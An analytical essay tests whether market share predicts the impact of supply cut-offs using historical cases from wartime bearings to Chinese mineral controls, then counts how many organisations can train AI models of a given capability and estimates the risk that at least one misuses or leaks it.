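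To test how well market share predicts the effect of a cut-off, we need a definite forecast, because "a large share gives power" fits almost any result. The simplest forecast is that the target's use falls by the controller's share of supply and stays down until the control ends. A controller with half the supply would halve the target's use. Few people would defend a rule this crude, but it predicts the size and duration of the fall, so we can check it against past cases.

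### German ball bearings, 1943–44

Ball bearings let moving parts turn with little friction, and the German armed forces needed them in aircraft, tanks and lorries. Plants near Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). The Survey's staff examined captured factory records and questioned thousands of Germans at the end of the war.

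On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt. Output there in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. If Schweinfurt had been making half of Germany's ball bearings and the other factories carried on as before, Germany was making about two-thirds of its usual number (50 + 0.35 × 50 = 67.5 per cent). If each tank had needed a fixed number of bearings, arms production would have fallen by up to a third once stocks ran out.

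Arms production hardly changed. In a VoxEU column, the economic historian Mark Harrison puts the observed effect near zero and explains it with a 1962 article by the economist Mancur Olson on how the Allies chose their targets. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain bearings, simple sleeves for a shaft to turn in, would have worked. Manufacturers switched to plain bearings in those machines, which left enough ball bearings for the machines that needed them. Germany also took workers and equipment from other industries and rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites that were harder to bomb.

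Germany's time to replicate its bearing production was short because its whole economy had a lot of slack, rather than because of anything specific to bearings. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that much of German industry worked a single shift throughout the war, that machinery was plentiful, and that stocks of goods were high in the early years. Arms output tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942, mostly because factories became more efficient.

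The Schweinfurt raids are a weaker test than they look because the Americans couldn't keep them up. They lost 36 of 200 bombers in August and 62 of 228 in the second raid on 14 October, when another 138 were damaged. After that they suspended raids deep into Germany without fighter escorts. A former member of the Survey's staff recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that the attacks "raised no enduring difficulty for the Germans". The Germans could still have had a difficult autumn, and the raids don't show what a year without Schweinfurt would have done.

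Olson thought cutting off supplies failed mainly when the target was rich, and so had many inessential uses to give up, and when the cut was only partial. His example of a cut that worked is German oil. Germany had lost access to Romania's oilfields by August 1944 and depended on plants that made synthetic fuel as a substitute for imports. Repeated bombing pushed their output below what the armed forces used. When Germany attacked through the Ardennes in December, its plans relied on capturing Allied fuel.

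Market share and substitutes lead to the same conclusion about oil, because the Allies could reach nearly all of the remaining supply and engines built for petrol could not run without it. They lead to different conclusions about British food, another of Olson's cases. Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad before the war, and by 1942 German submarines and the other demands of war had cut food imports to half their early wartime rate. Calories per person stayed roughly constant because Britain grew more food and gave up some less necessary uses of it.

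### Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration closed two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the main chemical ingredient that illegal methamphetamine makers used. A recent law had ended a record-keeping exemption for some distributors and let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the cut-off tripled the price of the drug and reduced its purity from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, admissions to treatment by 35 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

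The share-only rule worked well here at first. The controller removed a little over half of the supply, and use fell by about half on two of the three measures. The cut-off formula is consistent with this. If outside suppliers added nothing in the first weeks, and the price tripled when half the supply was lost, the implied demand elasticity is about 0.63, since 2^(1/0.63) is about 3.

The rule gets the duration wrong. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to theirs within 18 months, although the two companies stayed closed. Nobody had to invent or build much, presumably because other dealers already sold the same chemical and only had to find the customers. An analyst who watched only the price would have dated the recovery more than a year too early, because buyers were paying the old price for a much weaker drug.

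Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to a highly concentrated market for the ingredient, and doubt that it would be easy to repeat with drugs such as cocaine and heroin. The effects of later American rules on ordinary shops support their view. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that state limits on selling medicines that contain the ingredient cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the drug's price from a stricter rule that required a prescription, and suggest that production may have moved to other states. Closing two large suppliers affected the whole market for months, while restricting thousands of small sellers mostly affected small producers.

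The close match between a share of more than half and a fall of about half may be partly coincidence. *Precursor to crime*, a later thesis, notes that Dobkin and Nicosia's data come only from California. Drug makers there may have relied on the two companies more or less than makers elsewhere did.

### Rare earths, 2010

China supplied more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2010, when it restricted exports after a territorial dispute with Japan. The share-only rule implies that Japanese industry would have had to manage almost without them. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the episode as a best case for a sanction and still find that Japan avoided the harm. Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, attributes this to new sources of supply, the difficulty of administering an embargo and quick adjustment in the world market.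 Users soon found enough material, but Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, report that prices outside China rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until Beijing relaxed the restrictions after a World Trade Organization ruling. These findings can both be right, because many products contain so little rare earth that a manufacturer can pay many times the old price and keep going. Alfaro and colleagues also find a surge of patents outside China for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. From 2010 to 2018, the industries outside China that depended on rare earths most increased their exports faster than other industries did. In their model, the restriction does considerable damage to other countries if technology is held fixed, but this innovation removes almost all of the loss.

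### Russian gas, 2022

Russia supplied a little over half of Germany's gas imports in 2021, and Germany produces little gas of its own. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued about whether the country could survive without Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a sudden stop could cause the worst economic crisis since the Second World War. In March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors forecast that ending all Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5 to 3 per cent of GDP.

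Much of the disagreement was about substitution. Suppose gas accounts for 1 per cent of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 30 per cent. If every product needed a fixed amount of gas, output would fall by 30 per cent. In the standard model that allows some substitution, with *s* as the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else:

new output ÷ old output = (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.7^((*s* − 1) / *s*))^(*s* / (*s* − 1))

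| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why reasonable people could differ so much. An elasticity of 0.1 is very low, but it is enough to reduce the predicted loss from a catastrophe to a recession. Such forecasts are also fragile, because an economist who assumed 0.1 when the true value was 0.05 would have underestimated the loss by a factor of about five, and statistical studies can't easily distinguish the two values in advance.

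Russia reduced gas deliveries from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline around the end of August. Germany's gas use in 2022 was about 14 per cent below the average of the previous four years, far less than the halving that the share-only rule implies. A 2023 review by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, which Alfaro and colleagues cite, describes how firms and households used less gas, used it more efficiently and bought from other suppliers. They had good reason to, because European wholesale gas prices had risen to more than ten times their early 2021 level. Chemical companies and other heavy users cut production sharply, but the economy as a whole grew in 2022 and shrank by 1 per cent or less in 2023.

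New supply arrived quickly because most of it needed no new building in Germany. Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium could send more through existing pipelines. Germany opened its first terminal for shipped gas in December 2022, after months of construction rather than the usual years. Its storage sites hold about three months of normal use. With a controlled share of about 55 per cent, full storage covers the whole gap for five to six months.

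The outcome fits the estimates by Bachmann and his co-authors far better than it fits predictions of a collapse, but it doesn't confirm the range they gave. They analysed an abrupt stop in the spring, whereas Germany had until the end of August to fill its storage. The winter was also mild, the government spent heavily to support households and firms, and nobody can observe how much Germany would have produced with Russian gas.

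### Gallium and germanium, from 2023

China makes about 98 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. It began requiring export licences for both in 2023, and in late 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials used in cutting tools.

Judged by market share alone, China's gallium ban should have been among the most damaging controls on record. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the United States about $3.4 billion of GDP, roughly 0.01 per cent. Its researchers expect a 30 per cent cut in neodymium supply to cause a loss more than 170 times as large. Both figures come from models and could be badly wrong, but market share cannot explain the difference between them, because China has a larger share of gallium than of neodymium.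 The difference comes from the models' assumptions about how easily users can do without each metal and how much production depends on it.

Krishnan roughly estimates that makers of civilian power devices could manage without gallium within months, but military radar has fewer alternatives. The best evidence on demand is the fivefold rise in germanium prices, which implies that supply and demand together responded very little.

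New gallium supply depends more on money than on know-how. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it when cheap Chinese metal made it unprofitable. They or others could start production if they expected the high price to last, but China's one-year suspension of its ban on exports to America makes that harder to judge.

The case is therefore unfinished, but so far the price has been high and no large loss to the American economy has been reported. That fits an explanation based on substitutes and small quantities better than one based on a 98 per cent market share. But the ban covered only one buyer, and the American economy may have held up partly because metal can reach its factories through other countries.

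### Rare-earth magnets, 2025

Market share worked best as a predictor in April 2025, when China restricted exports of six rare earths and of the magnets that contain them. Market share alone implied severe shortages wherever buyers couldn't get licences, which is consistent with Ford's factory closure and Washington's quick retreat on tariffs.

The other measures would have supported the same warning as market share. Carmakers had no quick replacement for the magnets in their existing designs, and new American mines and magnet plants could not have filled the gap within months. Since both methods would have made the same correct forecast, this case doesn't show which is better.

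Comparing the magnet controls with the 2010 restriction is more informative, since China's share of refining was around 90 per cent both times. In 2010 Japan kept its factories supplied and Beijing's restriction ended with a defeat at the World Trade Organization. In 2025 the United States gave way within weeks. Something other than share must explain the difference, and stocks are a plausible explanation, since they varied so widely between carmakers in 2025. The controls also differed in form, and a carmaker has a harder time replacing magnets, which are finished parts made to its own specification, than a magnet maker has replacing raw material. However, both explanations were proposed after the event, and a third possibility is that the two governments wanted different things.

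### Who imposes sanctions

Six cases can support only modest conclusions, so a larger sample would help. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) compares a calculated measure of power with the historical record of economic coercion. It uses a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries in 2022. For each of the 3,160 pairs of economies, its model cuts 90 per cent of the trade between the two and calculates how much economic activity each loses after buyers and sellers have looked for other partners.

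The model assumes that 30 per cent of the displaced trade finds no new partner and that prices stay fixed, as they might in the first months. Inputs from different industries are poor replacements for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a factory that lacks coal can't make up for it with extra steel. The model measures power by the asymmetry in losses, which is the difference between the two sides' losses, each as a fraction of its own economy, divided by their sum. Ending trade between the United States and Canada would reduce Canada's economic activity by 9.3 per cent and the United States' by 1.0 per cent, which gives an asymmetry of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

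For the historical test, Bhattathiripad and Veetil collected 45 government decisions to restrict trade in goods between 1998 and 2022, of which 36 started a conflict and 9 were retaliation. They ran the model on the trade table for the year of each decision and treated a coalition as a single actor. They repeated the test on 185 episodes from the Global Sanctions Data Base, a large academic collection.

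| Sample | Sender was the stronger side | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that started a conflict | 32 of 36 | 89% |
| The same, without the United States and China as senders | 16 of 19 | 84% |
| Retaliation | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 170 of 185 | 92% |
| The same, without the United States | 123 of 138 | 89% |
| The same, without the United States or China | 94 of 109 | 86% |

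If initiators were equally likely to be the stronger or weaker side, 32 or more of the 36 would be the stronger side about once in a million tries. The same calculation for the 19 decisions by other senders gives about one in 450. In two of the four exceptions, Saudi Arabia against Canada in 2018 and China against Japan in 2010, the two sides were almost equal. In the other two, India against China in 2020 and Pakistan against India in 2019, the initiator was clearly weaker and acted after political or territorial shocks.

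A coin toss is an easy benchmark to beat. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 other economies in the 2022 table, so a test on American sanctions can hardly fail, as Bhattathiripad and Veetil acknowledge. Predicting that the larger economy imposes the sanction might do nearly as well, because a given loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. The two records also overlap, with 116 of the 185 episodes matching at least one of the 45 decisions by target and year. The trade table omits Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, which excludes many of the best-known sanctions.

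The test also covers only who starts a sanction, not whether it works. The United Nations' targeted sanctions have rarely changed a target's behaviour, so being stronger than the target is not enough to make a sanction work.

The model also cannot identify a chokepoint. Its main estimates apply the same 30 per cent to magnets and to shirts, so a country's loss depends mostly on how much it trades with the partner and what its industries do with the goods. But among economies of similar size, most of the variation in power comes from the size of their trade with each partner relative to their own activity, which is closer to the controlled share than to a share of the world market. Alliances also affect power. Of the 37 economies that sanctioned Russia in 2022, 31 were individually more exposed to Russia than Russia was to them, but as a coalition they were the stronger side.

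### Hindsight and missing cases

The case for measuring substitutes, demand and replication time looks stronger after a cut-off than it did before. The demand elasticity of 0.63 for methamphetamine was calculated from the price rise it is supposed to explain, so it isn't a prediction of that rise. The Allies learned how much slack German industry had from its records after the war, and a planner in 1943 had no easy way to find out how many German machines could run on plain bearings. With three or four measures to choose from, an analyst who knows the result can nearly always find one that accounts for it.

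The German gas forecast is the best evidence against the suspicion that these measures only work in hindsight, because Bachmann and his colleagues published it about five months before the main pipeline stopped. The forecast took substitution into account, and it came much closer to what happened than the confident predictions based on dependence, which it contradicted. One forecast could have been right by luck, but some of the information for magnets and gallium was also available beforehand, including how long mines take to build and which devices can use another material.

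Threats that work without a cut-off are a bigger problem, because they are missing from the record of cut-offs. Suppose a government threatens 40 targets, 20 over strong chokepoints and 20 over weak ones. Fifteen targets in the first group give in at once, and none in the second group do. The government carries out the other 25 threats, so a historian who studies cut-offs finds 20 over weak chokepoints and 5 over strong ones. The historian concludes that most cut-offs fail, although threats over strong chokepoints succeeded three times out of four.

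This selection probably makes market share look like a worse predictor than it is. Both sides can see the controller's share, but the target knows more about its own stocks and what its engineers could redesign. A target facing a 95 per cent share is likely to resist only if it has some way to cope. The recorded high-share cut-offs therefore include unusually many targets with good substitutes, and share will appear to predict little among them. The same distortion affects any other measure that both sides can see beforehand. It has less effect on factors that only the target knows about, but a controller cannot easily use those to predict the outcome.

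Bhattathiripad and Veetil's figures suggest that observed sanctions come from a narrow range of relationships. Relationships with an asymmetry above 0.8 make up 31 per cent of all pairs of economies but 71 per cent of the episodes in which the sender was the stronger side. If nearly every sanction comes from a much stronger country, differences in strength among those cases will explain little about which sanctions worked, even if strength matters a great deal.

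The bearing raids and the 1995 closures avoid part of this problem because nobody was bargaining: the bombers gave no warning, and the drug makers had nothing to concede. But those who chose the targets did so because supply was concentrated, so only the later rules on shops allow a comparison with inputs that had many suppliers.

### The six cases compared

Market share alone predicted well in the first few months of a cut-off without warning, when users had almost no stocks and other suppliers hadn't yet reacted, as with methamphetamine. It also predicted well when the share was close to the whole supply of something users couldn't replace in time, as with magnets in 2025 and German oil in 1944. It predicted poorly over longer periods and wherever the input had many uses of different value. The gallium and germanium row is provisional because the suspension of the American ban lasts only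 a year.

| Case | Controlled share | Substitutes and demand | Time to new supply | Forecast from share alone | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball bearings, 1943–44 | About 50% under attack, about a third of output lost in September 1943 | Plain bearings did many of the same jobs | Short, because industry had idle capacity | A third fewer bearings, and weapons output down with them | Almost no effect on arms production |
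| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | More than 50% | Users had few alternatives at first | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity | Use halves and stays down | Use roughly halved, then recovered |
| Rare earths, 2010 | More than 90% | Users paid more and learned to use less | New sources appeared while the restriction lasted | Use nearly stops | Prices rose 10- to 45-fold, but Japan avoided the bite |
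| Russian gas to Germany, 2022 | A little over 50% of imports | Households and firms cut use, and heavy users cut output | Immediate through existing pipelines, about four months for the first gas terminal | Use halves | Use fell about 14% in 2022, without a deep recession |
| Gallium and germanium, from 2023 | About 98% and 60% | Good for some civilian devices, poor for military ones | Probably years, and dependent on prices staying high | Gallium far more damaging than germanium | Germanium prices rose fivefold, with no large reported loss to the economy |
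| Rare-earth magnets, 2025 | About 90% of refining | Almost none in the short term | Years | Severe shortage | Ford closed a factory within weeks, and Washington made concessions |

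## How many actors can train an AI model at a given level of capability?

When country A cuts off the factory's metal, the damage depends on what the refiners in B and C can supply. Likewise, the strength of a control on an AI capability depends on how many developers beyond its reach can build an equally capable model. Suppose a government makes every AI developer on its territory withhold models that are good at breaking into computer networks. The control fails once enough developers elsewhere can train an equally good model.

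One outside developer can be enough to undermine the control if it publishes an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because it then supplies everybody who has the chips to run it. By contrast, the refiner in C can sell only what its furnaces produce, so a small refiner leaves most of the gap open. If the open-weight developer had a tiny market share beforehand, the HHI would have given it almost no weight. An outside developer that sells access and screens its customers does much less harm to the control, so the analyst has to find out how outside developers distribute their models as well as how many there are.

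### Four ways to count

Discussions of how many actors can build advanced AI often mix up four counts: models trained with more than some threshold of computation, organisations that have trained such a model, organisations with enough chips to train one, and organisations whose models have the capability in question.

The companies that have trained large models may not be the same ones that can train a model with a given capability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion calculations). Company P has trained four such models, all good at breaking into networks. Company Q has trained one, which makes videos. Company R rents enough chips to train one but hasn't tried. Company S has too few chips, but it used an efficient method to build a smaller model that breaks into networks as well as P's do.

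Two organisations, P and Q, have trained the five models above the threshold. Three organisations have enough chips to train one, and two, P and S, have the capability. A government that monitored only the developers of large models would therefore monitor Q, a video company, and miss S.

A regulator deciding how many inspectors to hire needs to know how many models there are, but a government judging whether a control will hold needs to know who has the capability now and who has enough chips to get it next.

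### Large models and their developers

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a list of AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The list's newest entries date from mid-2025, when it had 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu AI had trained one or two each.

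Seven of the 12 are American. A control that bound only American developers would have left five outside suppliers: three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia. If France joined, four would remain. The five suppliers may still depend on American chips, which would give Washington some influence over what they train next but none over the models they already have.

Many developers don't disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch often infers it from test scores. It fits a curve to models with known computation and reads off the amount that matches the undisclosed model's score. When Epoch tested this method by estimating each known model's computation from the others, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The only entries from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection have estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so if these are about 10 per cent too high, a quarter of the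 developers would drop off the list. Epoch also names 22 models not on the list that might be above the threshold.

The number of developers will probably keep rising. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and puts the cost of training one at tens of millions of dollars. An older threshold suggests how far the number could rise. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That took about four years. The 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP took a little over two, although each training run cost far more.

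### Who has enough chips

A rough estimate of how many organisations could train a model of a given size can start with the number of chips needed. If one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations (FLOP) a second during training, well below its advertised peak, it does about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 3,200 H100s, a run of 10^26 needs 32,000, and a run of 10^27 needs 320,000.

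Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, in H100 equivalents, five American developers used at the end of 2025 on chips they owned or rented. The last column applies the arithmetic above to Epoch's median estimates.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Share that a 10^27 run would occupy for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 18% |
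| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 20% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 32% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 52% |

A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy less than 1 per cent of the chips of any of the five, and plenty of other developers could manage one too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its reference estimate is that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide. About ten million of these were outside the five, enough in principle for some 3,000 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Most of those chips are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or serve cloud customers, and many aren't linked closely enough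 for one large run. Even so, a global shortage of chips isn't what keeps the number of developers near 12, though it might limit the number who could train at 10^27 FLOP.

An organisation also needs many more chips than the final run uses. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how developers first use computing power on experiments at various scales. If the final run took a fifth of the total (an invented share), a company aiming for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need 16,000 chips over that period instead of 3,200. A newcomer might need fewer experiments if it copies published methods, or more if it makes mistakes.

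Access to chips can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which greatly changed what each company could train without any new construction. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, while five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government that can give orders to those five could stop many would-be developers at once by controlling whom they rent to. Here a large market share does help the controller, provided the remaining 29 per cent is hard to rent.

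Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, because Epoch knows that part of the industry best. The biggest gap in the estimates is therefore the lack of data on Chinese developers, which American controls would be most likely to target.

### Who already has the capability

To count the organisations that have reached a capability, an analyst picks a test, sets the score that counts as having the capability, and lists every organisation with a model at or above that score, regardless of the amount of computation used.

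GPT-4 was the clear leader for most of its first year. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, by the programmer Willison (March 2024), reports that four other companies then released models at or near its level within four weeks. A count of organisations at GPT-4's level would have risen from one at the start of February to about five a month later, and a control that relied on OpenAI being alone would have lost its basis. Each of the four companies must have started work long before, so counting the organisations known to have a capability can give late warning that others are developing it.

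No later model has led the Epoch AI index of language-model capability for as long as GPT-4 did. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That is good evidence of close competition, but it doesn't show how many companies are competing, because two companies could swap first place 17 times.

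DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a real counterpart of Company S. According to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 came within about 10 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a general quality score, with about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. That puts the model well below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek isn't among Epoch's 12 developers, even though it was one of the most important outside suppliers in the world for many purposes.

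A general score is a poor measure of a particular danger, because a model can do well at mathematics and school exams but badly at finding flaws in software. The analyst also has to decide whether to count an organisation that adapts someone else's open-weight model. Such an organisation has the capability but hasn't shown that it could train the model. It counts if the aim is to stop people using the capability, but not if the aim is to stop them developing the next one. This choice affects more organisations as open-weight models improve. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026.

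### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training computation (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

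The next step divides this training computation among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023 about 90 per cent of training computation went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The size of the largest run is uncertain, so the simulation draws it at random between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training computation. It then adds models of each size until the computation for that size runs out. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the table gives the medians, with the range containing 90 per cent of the results in brackets.

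| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023 and found every observed number within their 90 per cent range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker because the data they fitted the model to, from 2017 to 2023, included the test years. Comparing their estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024 with the 24 that Epoch found is a better test, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model at its observed value.

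The forecast is also likely to be too low for a reason that Kumar and Manning acknowledge. Their data come from Epoch's database of notable models, which only includes models that are, for example, highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Nearly every model close to the largest qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 counted as notable. By 2028 the database could similarly miss many models at 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is three models above 10^28 FLOP by then, so a model at 10^25 would have used less than a thousandth of their training compute and be easy to overlook.

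Epoch made its own projection for 10^26 FLOP in May 2025. It varied three inputs: spending on the largest training run, the total number of notable models each year, and the number of models close to the largest. Its median was about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gave about 10 and 61, and an aggressive one gave about 80 and 528. These counts treat all versions developed from one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built from V3, count as one.

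So far, the forecast for 10^25 FLOP has held up. Epoch's list grew from 24 models at the end of 2024 to 33 by mid-2025. Another nine in the second half would have made 42, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, roughly the rate Kumar and Manning forecast for 2026.

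The forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute look too high, at least on public evidence. Epoch's list has only two models with estimates above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, brings the total to three, which is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Epoch had projected about ten. In September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known training run.

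Secrecy explains part of the shortfall, because Epoch has had little data on leading developers' closed models since early 2025. Some companies also chose smaller training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the shortfall each explanation accounts for, so the forecast for 10^26 FLOP remains largely untested.

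Forecasts of the number of models are also a poor guide to the number of actors. Epoch's list has nearly three models per developer, and the ratio could rise if a few rich companies release models more often. The analyst can't take the number from regulators either. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies received requests from the European Commission in August 2026, but a company can receive a request without having trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

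### Fixed and moving thresholds

A threshold fixed in FLOP measures capability less well each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year. A capability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 7 × 10^23 in 2026, less than a tenth of the European threshold. Most organisations with that capability would then fall below the threshold, and the models above it would be far more capable than GPT-4.

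The link between computation and capability has weakened for other reasons too. Developers now get some of their improvements after pretraining or by letting the model compute for longer before it answers, so Epoch declined to infer the training computation of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that different kinds of model use very different amounts of computation, which is why three video generators are on Epoch's list. It also objects that training computation doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The report still considers computation perhaps the most attractive cost-based measure, because the others are hard to compare between developers. However, it advises against using computation alone.

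Some researchers suggest a threshold that moves with the largest model. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest one in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent ranges running from 6 to 35. Their median forecast for new models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

The moving count stays flat mostly because the simulation assumes that developers will keep dividing their computation between large and small models in the same proportions as in the past, and because the threshold rises as fast as the largest model does. In the actual data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. If one company trained a model 20 times as large as anyone else's, the count would drop to one, even though no other developer had lost any capability.

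Whether to count organisations at the moving frontier or at a fixed capability depends on the aim of the control. If the aim is to stay ahead, the count at the frontier matters, because a rival that reaches last year's level is still a year behind. If the aim is to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, such as help with making a biological weapon, the count at a fixed capability matters. A model that can give that help is just as dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere, unless the better one also strengthens defences.

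Bernardi and colleagues argue that as training gets cheaper, a control on everyone who can reach a fixed level of capability covers ever smaller organisations, and perhaps one day private individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Controls that apply to whichever developers are leading stay manageable for longer. They conclude that society has to adapt to older capabilities as these spread, for instance by defending computer networks better. In effect, they concede that controls on a fixed capability eventually fail, and that their value is in giving society time to adapt.

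### The chance that at least one actor fails

Suppose each organisation with a dangerous capability has a 5 per cent chance of misusing it or letting it leak, and that one organisation's conduct has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given organisation avoids both is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.95^*n*. With *p* as the chance of failure for each, the chance that at least one fails is:

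1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Number of actors | At 1% each | At 5% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |

If each actor has a 5 per cent chance of failure, at least one failure becomes more likely than not once there are 14 actors. If the 5 per cent is a yearly risk, the total risk depends on the number of actors multiplied by the number of years, so five actors over three years have a 54 per cent chance of at least one failure.

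Nobody has measured the 5 per cent, but failures of this kind do happen. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request, and that the French company Mistral deliberately released some models without safeguards. They expect developers' decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows.

That variety matters because actors carry different risks. Four careful organisations with a 1 per cent chance each and one careless one with a 20 per cent chance also give a total of about 23 per cent. If a government could stop one of the careful organisations, the total would fall only to 22 per cent, whereas stopping the careless one would cut it to 4 per cent. A controller with limited influence therefore gains more from knowing which actor is careless than from reducing the number of actors.

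The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and they often won't be. Several developers may rent from the same cloud company, run the same faulty security software or attract the same team of hackers. In the extreme case, all fail or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is 5 per cent whether there are 5 actors or 30.

For an intermediate case, suppose that one year in ten is bad because someone discovers a flaw in software that everybody uses. Each actor has a 41 per cent chance of failing in a bad year and a 1 per cent chance in any other year, which still averages 5 per cent. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is then about 14 per cent for 5 actors and 33 per cent for 30, compared with 23 and 79 per cent if the actors failed independently.

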